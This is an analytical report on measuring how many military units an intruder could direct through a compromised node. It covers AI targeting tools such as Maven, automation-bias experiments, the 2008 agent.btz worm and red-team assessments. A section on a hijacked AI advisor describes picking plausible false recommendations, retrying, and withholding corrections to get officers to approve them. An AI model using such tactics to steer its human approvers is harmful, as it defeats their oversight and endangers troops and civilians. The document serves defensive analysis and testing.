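Requiring an officer to approve a change protects the force only if she would refuse a bad one. In the invented force, officers must approve all orders at C and F, so P's direct command reach is limited to D's 10 drones, or 25% of the force. If those officers approved everything P suggested, an intruder who controlled P could move 30 units, or 75% of the force, and 20 of them would move with a real officer's approval.

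People disagree about whether to count those 20 units. Some think the machine's reach ends where a human makes the decision, while others think it includes people who usually take the machine's advice.

### Responsibility and prediction

US officials take the first view. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces AI agents that offer commanders targeting options, and says that "commanders remain in charge of every decision". Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

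An officer can refuse a recommendation, may have information the machine lacks, and answers for the result. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), an opinion piece, adds that a human commander can slow a decision down. Counting advice may also be impractical, because if everyone who listens to a machine fell within its reach, a weather program's reach would include the air force.

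The argument for counting these people is that an intruder cares whether the aircraft take off, not who was responsible. A hijacked weather program could keep aircraft on the ground, although it couldn't make them attack anything.

Command reach is a prediction about what units will do, so it has to depend on how often officers approve P's recommendations. The first view still seems right in law and ethics, because an officer who approves a bad plan can't pass the blame to P.

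### Weighting each officer by acceptance

Expected indirect command reach is a sum over everyone who receives the node's recommendations:

expected indirect command reach = sum of (chance that the recipient accepts × units the recipient can task) ÷ all units in the force

If the officer at C accepts half of P's bad recommendations, she adds 0.5 × 12 = 6 units. If the officer at F accepts a quarter, he adds 0.25 × 8 = 2. With D's 10 drones, P's expected reach is 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 units.

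| Chance that C accepts | Chance that F accepts | Expected indirect reach | Total with D's drones | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 units | 10 units | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 units | 18 units | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18 units | 28 units | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 units | 30 units | 75% |

The first view amounts to using the top row whatever the officers actually do.

The chance that someone follows a recommendation depends on the kind of recommendation. The officer at C might accept almost any change to a take-off time but almost no order to bomb a friendly company, so an analyst needs a separate figure for each.

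The count is harder when P offers several plans. Suppose P always offers three and the officer always picks the third. Her rejection rate would be two-thirds, yet all 12 aircraft would fly a plan that P wrote. The players in Clark and colleagues' wargames were in a similar position, since they could reject the software's plans but not write their own.

### What an officer sees in Maven

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, gives such advice. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The user selects it, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. The Pentagon's AI chief,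 Cameron Stanley, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The older process was slow, but it presumably gave several people a chance to notice a mistake.

If an intruder who controlled this software could also press the button that orders the strike, the units would count as direct command reach. CSIS describes the user's side of the process but not how a unit verifies who sent the order.

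The number of recipients is growing. All the combatant commands use Maven (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026), and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). CSIS infers that Maven has roughly 80,000 users in total. Many of them presumably task no units, so they would add nothing to the sum.

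Officers may have little time to check AI recommendations. Tom's Hardware reports an official's claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also reports that an Army corps used Maven to match the work of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people. If 20 people split the review of 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different settings and commanders don't have to run the system at full speed.

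Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. An officer who relied on that draft to check a recommendation would be using reasoning from the same system that made the recommendation.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026, goes further. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that they will also recommend courses of action. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme says that keeping track of how every agent performs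 is a major challenge.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, a teammate described as a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an answer, and participants could change their own. The teammate's answer was right or wrong at random.

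Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure doesn't measure how often they accepted the advice, because it often matched their first answer. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for people with the most. An officer who has had one short course on AI might therefore be easier to mislead than one who has had none.

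For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

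Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it because the surveys were three years apart and the cadets were volunteers. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little to compare them with. Neither experiment used a language model as the adviser. Participants got a verdict on one aircraft, whereas an officer can ask P to explain itself, and its answers might persuade her or reveal that it is compromised.

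People can also accept AI recommendations out of organisational habit. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A crew with this practice will accept many errors, however sceptical its members are.

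Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could call for staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, so analysts should read the procedures before using a rate from an experiment. If F's procedure is to approve P's fire plans unless something looks wrong, a starting estimate near 100% makes more sense than 8.3%.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct output from machines. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

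Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4% of the cadets' counted rounds as rejections of correct AI advice, and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets is about the total number of their easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

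Still, a commander needs to know how often officers accept P's bad recommendations and how often they accept its good ones. P's indirect command reach depends on the first rate, and its usefulness depends on the second. An officer who refused every recommendation would cut P's reach through her to zero, but P would be no use to her.

Two officers can have the same approval record even if only one of them can tell good recommendations from bad. Suppose 95% of P's recommendations are good. One officer at C accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so she approves 86% overall. Another approves 86% of both good and bad. An intruder at P could expect to move 1.2 aircraft through the first officer with bad recommendations, and 10.3 through the second.

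### When an intruder chooses the errors

The experimenters made the AI wrong at random, but an intruder who controls P can choose which false recommendation to send, when, and to whom. Suppose one in twenty bad plans happens to fit what the officer at C already expects, and she would accept 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. If the errors were random, she would accept 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14% of bad plans. An intruder who could pick out the plans that fit her expectations would succeed 90% of the time, and the expected number of aircraft would rise from 1.7 to 10.8.

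The 8.3% for cadets also comes only from rounds in which they could check the answer against a guide. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because one feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice, but an intruder would prefer situations like those.

P could also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.3% chance of success, P would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 58% of the time. A real officer would probably become suspicious well before the tenth attempt.

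Other differences favour the defenders. An officer usually has more than ten seconds, can ask a colleague, and should scrutinise a plan to shell friendly troops more closely than a drawing of a wing. The experimental rates could therefore be too high for obviously bad orders and too low for plausible ones, and an analyst shouldn't use them in the formula without adjustment.

The findings about trust carry over better. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested system more is sensible when errors are accidental, but a hijacked P would keep the good test record it earned beforehand. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Military Times cites Pentagon data that Maven correctly identifies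 objects roughly 60% of the time, so its users have good reason to check. As such systems improve, users may check less, which would benefit an intruder who waited.

### Officers who share a false picture

When C's and F's mistakes are linked, the average stays at 18 units but the worst case becomes more likely, as it does when C and F share a software flaw. In the table, C accepts half of P's bad recommendations and F accepts a quarter. The last column assumes that both officers use the same map from P, and that anything convincing enough for F also convinces C.

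| Units that would act for P | Officers judge independently | Officers share one false picture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (neither accepts) | 37.5% | 50% |
| 18 (only F accepts) | 12.5% | 0% |
| 22 (only C accepts) | 37.5% | 25% |
| 30 (both accept) | 12.5% | 25% |
| Average | 18 units | 18 units |

Sharing the picture doubles the chance of losing all 30 units. It also makes the deception more likely to fail completely, so the average stays the same.

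The effect grows with the number of people. If 12 officers each controlled one aircraft and each had a 50% chance of accepting, the average would be 6 aircraft whether or not they judged independently. The chance of all 12 accepting would be about 1 in 4,000 if they judged independently, but 50% if they all believed or disbelieved the same map.

Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes Maven's interfaces as sharing "a live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. This helps units cooperate, but two officers who agree may not have reached their judgments independently, because both are relying on the same view.

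### Data that nobody treats as advice

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the record that targeting staff used was years out of date. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

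Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school. Former military officials blamed people instead. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials describing an investigation the Pentagon hasn't released.

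The case shows that a false record can go uncorrected through several human decisions. The database already listed the site as military, so nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation to treat it that way. US doctrine includes a separate step for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but the step is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it. No one has suggested that an intruder was involved, and one strike isn't enough to estimate how often people accept AI recommendations.

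In the invented force, this kind of influence changes the result for L. Its direct command reach is zero, but if it wrongly listed the fuel at one airfield as exhausted, the staff at C might move all 12 aircraft to another. They wouldn't think of this as taking L's advice. If they acted on such records 90% of the time, L's expected indirect command reach would be 10.8 units, or 27% of the force. That figure would apply only to orders that follow from a fuel shortage, so an intruder couldn't use false fuel records to make the aircraft attack.

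The same formula applies to the 10 infantry companies, which P can reach only by deceiving staff. If P's false reports led the officer in charge to move them 30% of the time, the companies would add 3 units to the earlier 18, making 21, or 52.5% of the force.

A node can even influence an order by withholding information. At Minab, the analyst's correction never reached the people who needed it. If P deleted a similar correction, units might act on the old record, and someone who checked only the messages P had sent would find nothing wrong.

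## What the 2008 agent.btz infection showed

An officer who trusts a false map can extend an intruder's reach, but the intruder first has to get onto the network she uses. The best-documented case of such an intrusion in the US military is agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that analysts found on classified networks in October 2008. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, and people who worked on the case disagree about who sent the worm and how much harm it did. The case matters for measuring command reach because the worm spread widely but, as far as anyone has reported, was never used to give an order to a unit.

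### From a flash drive to classified networks

*Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) gives the official account, which Lynn wrote while he was US deputy defence secretary. Someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code loaded itself onto a Central Command network, then spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. In a talk reported in *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, he said that until then the Pentagon had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

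*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) is a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew about the case. The worm had infected SIPRNet, which carries secret material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material. Both networks are normally "air-gapped", meaning physically separate from the internet.

People carried the worm across the gap on flash drives. It copied itself onto any drive plugged into an infected computer, then onto the next computer that used the drive. A Windows feature called autorun helped it spread by automatically starting programs on a drive. Campbell (2008) explains in *Malware Targets U.S. Military Computers* that troops often used flash drives to carry critical data in places without reliable wireless connections.

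Campbell also cites a report that the worm affected nearly three-quarters of the computers at the largest US base in Afghanistan. Softpedia's *A military base in Afghanistan was seriously affected* (2008) attributes a similar figure, 75%, to U.S. News & World Report, so both articles may rest on the same report.

### Operation Buckshot Yankee

An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed the worm because it was "beaconing", or sending signals to request instructions from a master computer. The agency's team realised they could answer the signals themselves, so they wrote a program that replied to a beacon with an order to shut down. It worked on a test server. The worm apparently could not check who was giving it orders, and the same weakness would let an intruder task a drone.

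The team ran this test first because they worried their fix might disrupt the programs battlefield commanders used. Removing the worm everywhere took much longer, since technicians had to isolate infected computers, take them offline and wipe their hard drives. The military called the whole response Operation Buckshot Yankee.

Strategic Command, which was responsible for defending the networks, also banned removable storage. Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008) dates the command's message to 14 November. Shachtman's *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives* (2008) reports that the ban covered CDs as well as flash drives, on both the secret and the unclassified networks. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports.

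Shachtman (2010) reports in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that new infections slowed in early 2009, but the clean-up took nearly 14 months. In February 2010, Strategic Command began to allow limited use of the drives again. US Cyber Command started work that May, combining units that had defended networks with units that had attacked them. Pentagon leaders had been considering such a merger before the worm appeared, but the clean-up gave them a strong argument for it.

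### Who sent it, and what it took

Lynn blames a foreign intelligence agency without naming it. Officials suspected Russia almost from the start, and Russia called the accusation "groundless". Some former officials told Nakashima that criminals might have written the worm to steal anything they could sell, while others were certain that its makers were targeting the Pentagon. An officer who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, "But who knows?" In December 2016, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed agent.btz to Russian intelligence services. The attribution strengthens the case against Russia, but it doesn't establish that the services aimed the worm at these networks.

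The starting point is also uncertain, because investigators collected thousands of flash drives but never identified the first infected one. Former officials thought someone in Afghanistan had most likely used a drive at an internet café and then on a classified machine. This is hard to reconcile with the official account that the infection began with one drive and one laptop in the Middle East, although Lynn may have had evidence he couldn't publish.

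No public evidence shows that any secrets left the networks. Lynn wrote only that the worm was "poised" to deliver operational plans. Nakashima's sources said they had found no sign that it ever contacted its master computer. Shachtman notes that SIPRNet and JWICS had very few internet connections it could have used to do so, but officers who took part in the clean-up told him it was unclear whether any information got out.

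Lynn calls the infection the most significant breach of US military computers ever. But agent.btz was a variant of an older worm that the security company Symantec had rated "very low" risk in 2007, and turning off autorun would have done much to stop it. When Shachtman asked why a spy service would use such a weak tool, Lynn agreed that it wasn't the most capable threat but said that was his point, since even a weak tool had compromised the networks. This is a persuasive argument that the defences were poor. Symantec's rating covered only the software, while the damage also depended on which machines people plugged their drives into and how quickly anyone could respond.

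### Strategic Command couldn't count its computers

General Kevin Chilton, who led Strategic Command, needed to know how many machines the military had. In *2009 Cyberspace Symposium*, Chilton (2009) said that getting a number for SIPRNet and its unclassified counterpart took over 45 days, and added, "I'm not sure I got the right answer". He guessed that the head of the Army could count its M-16 rifles within 48 hours, because soldiers sign for their weapons. He pointed out that a misused rifle can hurt people only within its range, whereas a misused computer can affect operations on the other side of the world.

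Chilton explained a year later that part of the problem was that each organisation reported in its own way. He also couldn't find out how the computers were configured (Chilton (2010), in *2010 Cyberspace Symposium*), and Strategic Command couldn't get a simple count of the infected machines. So during the worst breach the Pentagon had known, nobody could say what share of the network was infected, because they knew neither the number of infected machines nor the total number of machines.

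A poor list of computers would affect the numerator of command reach, because an analyst can't check which units would obey a machine that isn't on the list. The denominator would be unaffected, since it is the number of units, which armies count carefully. By 2010, the Pentagon had about seven million computing devices on 15,000 networks, so even a list that was 99% complete would have left out 70,000 devices. Nearly all of them would probably have had no right to task anyone, but a few exceptions could matter a great deal.

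Leaving machines off the list can only make the estimate too low. Suppose the invented force has an old spare console that appears on no list but can still direct 4 of C's 12 aircraft with no human check. If P also holds valid credentials on the console, P's direct command reach is 14 units, or 35% of the force, but the analyst would report 10 units, or 25%.

### A link that wasn't on the network

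An attack graph from 2008 would probably have shown no route from the internet to SIPRNet, because no cable or radio link connected the two networks. To predict the spread, an analyst would have had to treat a flash drive as a link between every pair of machines that might use it. The analyst would also have needed to know which machines had autorun switched on, but Chilton could not find out how the machines were configured.

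With those facts, an analyst could easily have done the usual calculation, which assumes that an intruder who controls one machine that accepts drives gains every other machine that accepts them and runs their programs automatically. This gives the furthest the worm could spread, but not how fast. To predict that it would infect three-quarters of the machines on one base and fewer elsewhere, the analyst would also have needed to know how often people moved drives between machines, which probably nobody recorded.

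The military had rules about what people could plug into classified machines, but an analyst would have been wrong to leave out the link just because nobody was supposed to create it. With enough users, a rule can fail within days even if almost everyone follows it almost all the time. Suppose 1,000 people use both networks, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance on any day of carrying an infected drive across. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does so is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, for one day and less than 0.1% for a week.

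The ban didn't remove the link permanently. According to *Federal Times clarification USB policy*, the military described its February 2010 order as a return to limited use of government-owned devices only, not a repeal. That December, the Air Force ordered a stop to all transfers to removable media on SIPRNet. It wrote in the order, quoted in Neowin's *us air force bans removeable media*, that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur on classified networks". An accurate map would still have needed to include the drives two years after the worm.

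Mission dependency maps might have done better than attack graphs here. An interviewer who asked officers how they received combat imagery would have heard about the flash drives, because the work depended on them, as the officers' complaints about the ban suggest. The officers would have been less likely to mention an internet café.

The same gap could exist in the invented force. Suppose P has no network link to D and no credentials there, but a technician carries map updates from P to D on a flash drive every Monday. Measured from a network diagram, P's direct command reach would be zero. If an intruder at P could take over D by hiding a program on the drive, the true figure would be 25%.

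### Wide spread and no orders

Shachtman describes agent.btz as a worm that could search computers for data, open "backdoors" for later access and send out what it found. None of the published accounts describes it sending or changing an order to a unit, or trying to. Senior officials treated the worm as espionage, so they rejected proposals to attack copies of it on other countries' networks.

The worm's command reach in 2008 is unknown because nobody seems to have published a list of which infected machines could issue orders. A node that never sends an order can still have a high command reach, so the worm's was not necessarily zero. The worm was on a network that held commanders' battle plans. If one of its backdoors was on a machine that could task units, someone able to use that backdoor might have tasked those units.

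What the case does show is that the number of infected machines is a poor guide to the number of units at risk. Suppose a similar worm infects all five named nodes in the invented force:

| What the infection lets an intruder do | Nodes infected | Units the intruder could task |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, because no instructions get through | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| read files | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| control all software, with approvals at C and F on separate devices that the units verify | 5 of 5 | 10 (25%) |
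| control all software, with approvals at C and F in their own software | 5 of 5 | 30 (75%) |

Agent.btz seems to have been closest to the first row. It got past the air gap, but the gap apparently kept its makers from directing it. That protection wouldn't work against a worm with its orders built in, because it wouldn't need to receive instructions.

A worm can also affect a force without tasking anyone. In his 2009 speech, Chilton pointed out that aircraft maintenance instructions were on unclassified networks and vulnerable laptops, and asked his audience to imagine someone changing them. Mechanics who followed false instructions might ground the aircraft or make them unsafe.

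One case can't establish how often infections spread this far, or how often an intruder can task units. Analysts caught agent.btz because it kept sending signals, so a quieter program might never have entered the public record. If its makers only wanted documents, the lack of false orders is weak evidence about an intruder who wants to move aircraft. The networks have also changed. In 2008, soldiers used flash drives to carry data across gaps between networks that a common data layer is designed to close, and few of the machines that took those drives could have tasked a drone.

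### Counting and mapping since 2008

The Pentagon responded to the inventory problem. By May 2010, Chilton could point to shared databases that were starting to standardise reporting. The Pentagon was also installing software to monitor individual computers, a job it had previously planned to finish in 2015. Chilton was still asking for a common picture of the network that would show commanders where its physical links ran. A year earlier, he had complained of "black holes" on the existing picture, typically inside US military bases, whose staff treated the network as their own.

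Public statements from 2025 and 2026 don't settle whether officials can now produce an accurate count. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads both the Pentagon's cyber defence command and its network agency, said in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). He contrasted this with tanks and aircraft, whose readiness everyone understands. But he was talking about upkeep, and a force can fail to update its machines even when it knows exactly how many it has.

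Hicks, the Air Force major, reports that the Pentagon has inventories of its devices but no full map of what they do.

Stanton also worries about AI agents that defend the network. An agent might change a setting and cut off an infantryman's radio in the middle of a fight, so he won't allow one on the network unless its operators understand what it is doing. He suggested forecasting such effects with "digital twins", which are working software copies of a system. His example is about losing a radio, but a twin could in principle also test what would happen if an agent gave false orders. It would have to include the machines missing from the inventory, the drives people carry between networks and each unit's rules for accepting orders.

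## What table-top exercises and adversarial assessments can confirm

A digital twin, dependency map or attack graph that left out a forgotten console would give a wrong answer about P's reach, with no sign of the error. Professional weapons testers therefore give an estimate little weight until someone has tried to prove it wrong. The Swedish test of MulVAL supports this approach, because the tool's errors became apparent only after two teams had attacked the machines.

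The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to Congress on how well weapons work in realistic conditions. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, acknowledges that live tests can't cover every combat scenario and that simulations have to fill the gaps. But he wants testers to keep comparing the simulations' predictions with physical tests. Testers could check estimates of command reach the same way. If an analyst predicts that P can task ten drones and nothing else, a tester can take control of P and try to task an eleventh unit.

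### Talking through an attack

US testers usually start with a cyber table-top exercise, in which nobody touches the system. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) divides the participants into three teams. A control team runs the exercise. An operational team of users, maintainers and engineers plans a mission, and an opposing team plans cyber attacks to stop it. The opposing team needs only four to eight people, who should know how to attack networks. Preparation takes one to two months, and the analysis afterwards takes about as long.

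In the guide's worked example, two drones take turns watching a terrorist camp called Mordor for 24 hours, in case a leader called Sauron visits. The opposing team tries to prevent the drones from getting useful video. It presents its attacks one at a time, and the operational team explains what the crews would notice and which defences would hinder each attack. The organisers also encourage the operational team to suggest ways of disrupting its own mission.

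Each attack that affects the mission gets two scores from 1 to 5. The leader of the opposing team scores likelihood by considering how much the attack would cost and how often it would work. The leader of the operational team scores mission impact on a scale written for that mission. In the guide's sample scale, a delay under five minutes scores 1 and one over two and a half hours scores 5. Analysts record the attacks in a table, plot the scores on a five-by-five grid and recommend fixes.

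A table-top exercise is cheap, and a programme can hold one before its system exists. It also brings together people who know different things. The guide suggests questions for engineers, including how parts of the system establish trust in one another and whether machines have external USB ports. The first question could reveal whose orders a drone accepts, and the second might have exposed the route agent.btz used.

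The scoring measures lost missions better than it measures hijacked units. Suppose an intruder at P sends all ten drones to watch the wrong hill, and they arrive on time. Read literally, the sample scale would give this attack a 1 for delay, for loss of function and for leaked data, although no drone is watching the right hill. A sensible operational team would object to that score, and it could add a column for the number of units that obey a false order, since the guide lets each exercise choose its own measures.

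Analysts also list the attacks that do damage separately from the moves that get an intruder into a system or from one machine to the next. They score the moves for likelihood but not for mission impact. P's use of its credentials on D would therefore go on one list and the false order to the drones on the other, and somebody would have to combine the two to work out P's reach.

A table-top exercise can't correct a false assumption that all the participants share. In the Mordor example, the participants assume that only one portable terminal can control a drone at a time, and that the satellite links work. The first assumption is about command reach, and if a second terminal could also send orders, the exercise might never reveal it. The participants also leave some connected systems out of scope, including the radar aircraft and air traffic control.

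The Department of War intends the exercise to produce a representative set of attacks that later tests can check, not every possible attack. If no attack discussed reaches C's aircraft, that may only mean that nobody thought of one.

### Testing the working system

The Pentagon then runs two kinds of test on the system itself. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work openly with the people who run the system, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. In an adversarial assessment, a red team plays the enemy while the system's users carry out their mission. The testers record how far the red team got, when anyone noticed, how the users responded and what happened to the mission.

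In the invented force, a cooperative assessment should find P's credentials on D. An adversarial assessment could show whether a false order sent with those credentials actually moves a drone. It could also measure how long staff take to stop the false orders, which a map of permissions can't show. If a red team directed all ten drones for 40 minutes before staff stopped it, that would be just under seven unit-hours of false tasking.

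The Navy carried out a cooperative assessment of a long-range anti-ship missile in May 2025 and expected to carry out the adversarial assessment by the end of that year.

Tests don't always get an independent review. The Navy fired 30 Mk 48 torpedoes in two exercises in May 2025, partly to gather data on new software. In July, DOT&E stopped overseeing the torpedo's operational testing because the programme no longer counted as a major acquisition, so it didn't evaluate the firings. DOT&E still oversees tests of how well the torpedo destroys targets.

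### What the yearly assessments found

DOT&E also sends red teams into the exercises and networks of whole commands, which is closer to the scale needed to measure command reach. It supported 45 assessments in fiscal year 2021, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, and 49 the next year. By fiscal year 2025, the number had passed 70, and every combatant command had received at least some assessment.

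Only a minority of these events measured what an attack did to a mission during an exercise:

| Fiscal year | Events listed | Measured mission effects during an exercise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 49 | 13 | 27% |
| 2023 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 2025 | 72 | 16 | 22% |

The rest included physical break-ins, discussions, checks of network security and studies of particular technologies. Many of these could improve an analyst's map, but they wouldn't show whether a unit would obey a false order.

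DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for 2023 reports that relatively simple attacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions. The 2023 findings are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a network diagram, because the radio signal itself carries the harmful data and the attacker may not need a foothold on the network. A model that begins with a compromised node would miss this route unless the analyst also treated the aircraft's or vehicle's receiver as a node.

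Most of the commands assessed that year had effective defences at the edge of their networks, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded, at the expense of the mission. The second finding matters more here because command reach is about what happens after a compromise. However, it doesn't show how many units a red team could have tasked, because a mission can fail even if no unit receives a false order.

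Some results have favoured the defenders. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 describes at least two commands where red teams could not penetrate or move around the headquarters networks even when the organisers gave them access. This result is more informative than a failure to break in, because the teams didn't need to spend time on the perimeter.

In fiscal 2025, red teams used access they had gained at commands around the world to prepare attacks in other regions. DOT&E also warned that shared cloud services concentrate risks from several missions on the same infrastructure, and that links between systems magnify local weaknesses. These findings support the worry about common data layers. Six assessments that year examined the Joint Fires Network, a priority for Indo-Pacific Command. They found potential weaknesses early enough for developers to start fixing them,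 but the public account does not include how many units were at risk.

Methods for testing AI systems are less mature. In October 2024, DOT&E's programme joined researchers and the military services at an event that tested attacking and defending AI tools against each other. The programme was still developing its evaluation methods in fiscal 2025, so a commander who wanted P tested would not yet have had a settled procedure.

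### When a red team fails

If a red team that starts at P makes one of C's aircraft change course without an officer's approval, the estimate of ten drones is wrong. A failed attack is weaker evidence about the estimate, because red teams work under several limits.

Exercise rules are the first limit on what these assessments can confirm. Commanders hold exercises to train their staff, and an attack that shut down the network for three days would ruin the training. Exercise authorities have therefore seldom allowed realistic cyber effects. DOT&E said in 2021 that this restriction gave troops and leaders "a false sense of confidence". Some commands have since made their exercises more realistic, with Indo-Pacific Command in the lead. But in fiscal 2025, commands were still cautious about riskier attacks and allowed "controlled, low-impact effects".

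Sending false orders to armed aircraft would be dangerous and disruptive. Exercise controllers can instead write the consequences of what the red team achieved into the scenario. If they rule that an intruder on D has taken over its drones, the staff can practise their response, but the exercise has not tested whether the drones would have obeyed.

Ordinary exercises and tests are also limited by time, since they last one to two weeks and a foreign intelligence service can wait for months. DOT&E has tried to narrow the gap with longer operations. One in 2023 lasted about six months and used three red teams, which handed the access they gained to the teams in two large exercises.

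Red teams have also been short of people. DOT&E reported in 2023 that they had lost many of their most experienced members and that recovery would take years. In fiscal 2025, it observed that red teams needed more resources and were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Either better defences or weaker red teams could explain that difficulty.

A rough calculation shows how much the quality of the red team matters. Suppose engineers have split D into two machines so that P can task only five drones, and staff think there is an even chance that some route to the other five remains. If a two-week red team would find such a route 30% of the time, finding none lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 41%. For a team that would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%.

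Testers could estimate that success rate by planting a route themselves. They might leave a working credential on L and count how many teams find it within two weeks. The planted route would have to be about as difficult to find as a real one, which is hard to judge.

Organisers can also remove some of the other limits. To test command reach, they can give the red team control of P, since the question is what P could task once an intruder had it. They can use harmless orders in place of dangerous ones, though each kind of order needs its own substitute. A drone could accept a ten-metre change of course, or log an order and report that it would have obeyed. DOT&E has developed ways to safely insert the effects of false identification signals into aircraft flying in exercises, and it uses test ranges for attacks that would be too risky on a working network.

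### Fifty trials without a breach

Repeated failures to breach a limit are more informative than a single failure. If the limit holds in all of n trials, the statistical rule of three implies that the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence.

To see why, let p be the chance that the limit fails in any one trial. The chance of n trials with no breach is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

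p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the breach rate is roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If red teams tried 50 times to task more than five drones from P and never succeeded, the breach rate could still be up to about 6%.

| Trials with no breach | Highest breach rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
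| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

One clean exercise should reassure nobody, as the first row shows. The 16 in the third row is the number of events in fiscal 2025 that measured mission effects during exercises. These events covered different commands and missions, so their results can't be pooled. Even if all 16 had tested the same limit and none had broken it, a breach rate of 17% would still have been plausible. Running 300 trials at 16 a year would take almost 19 years.

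The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and represent real conditions. Fifty attempts by one team with one set of tools on one afternoon give a commander little more information than a single attempt. If the 50 trials were ten set-ups, each tried five times with the same result every time, the effective number of trials is ten and the bound rises to 26%.

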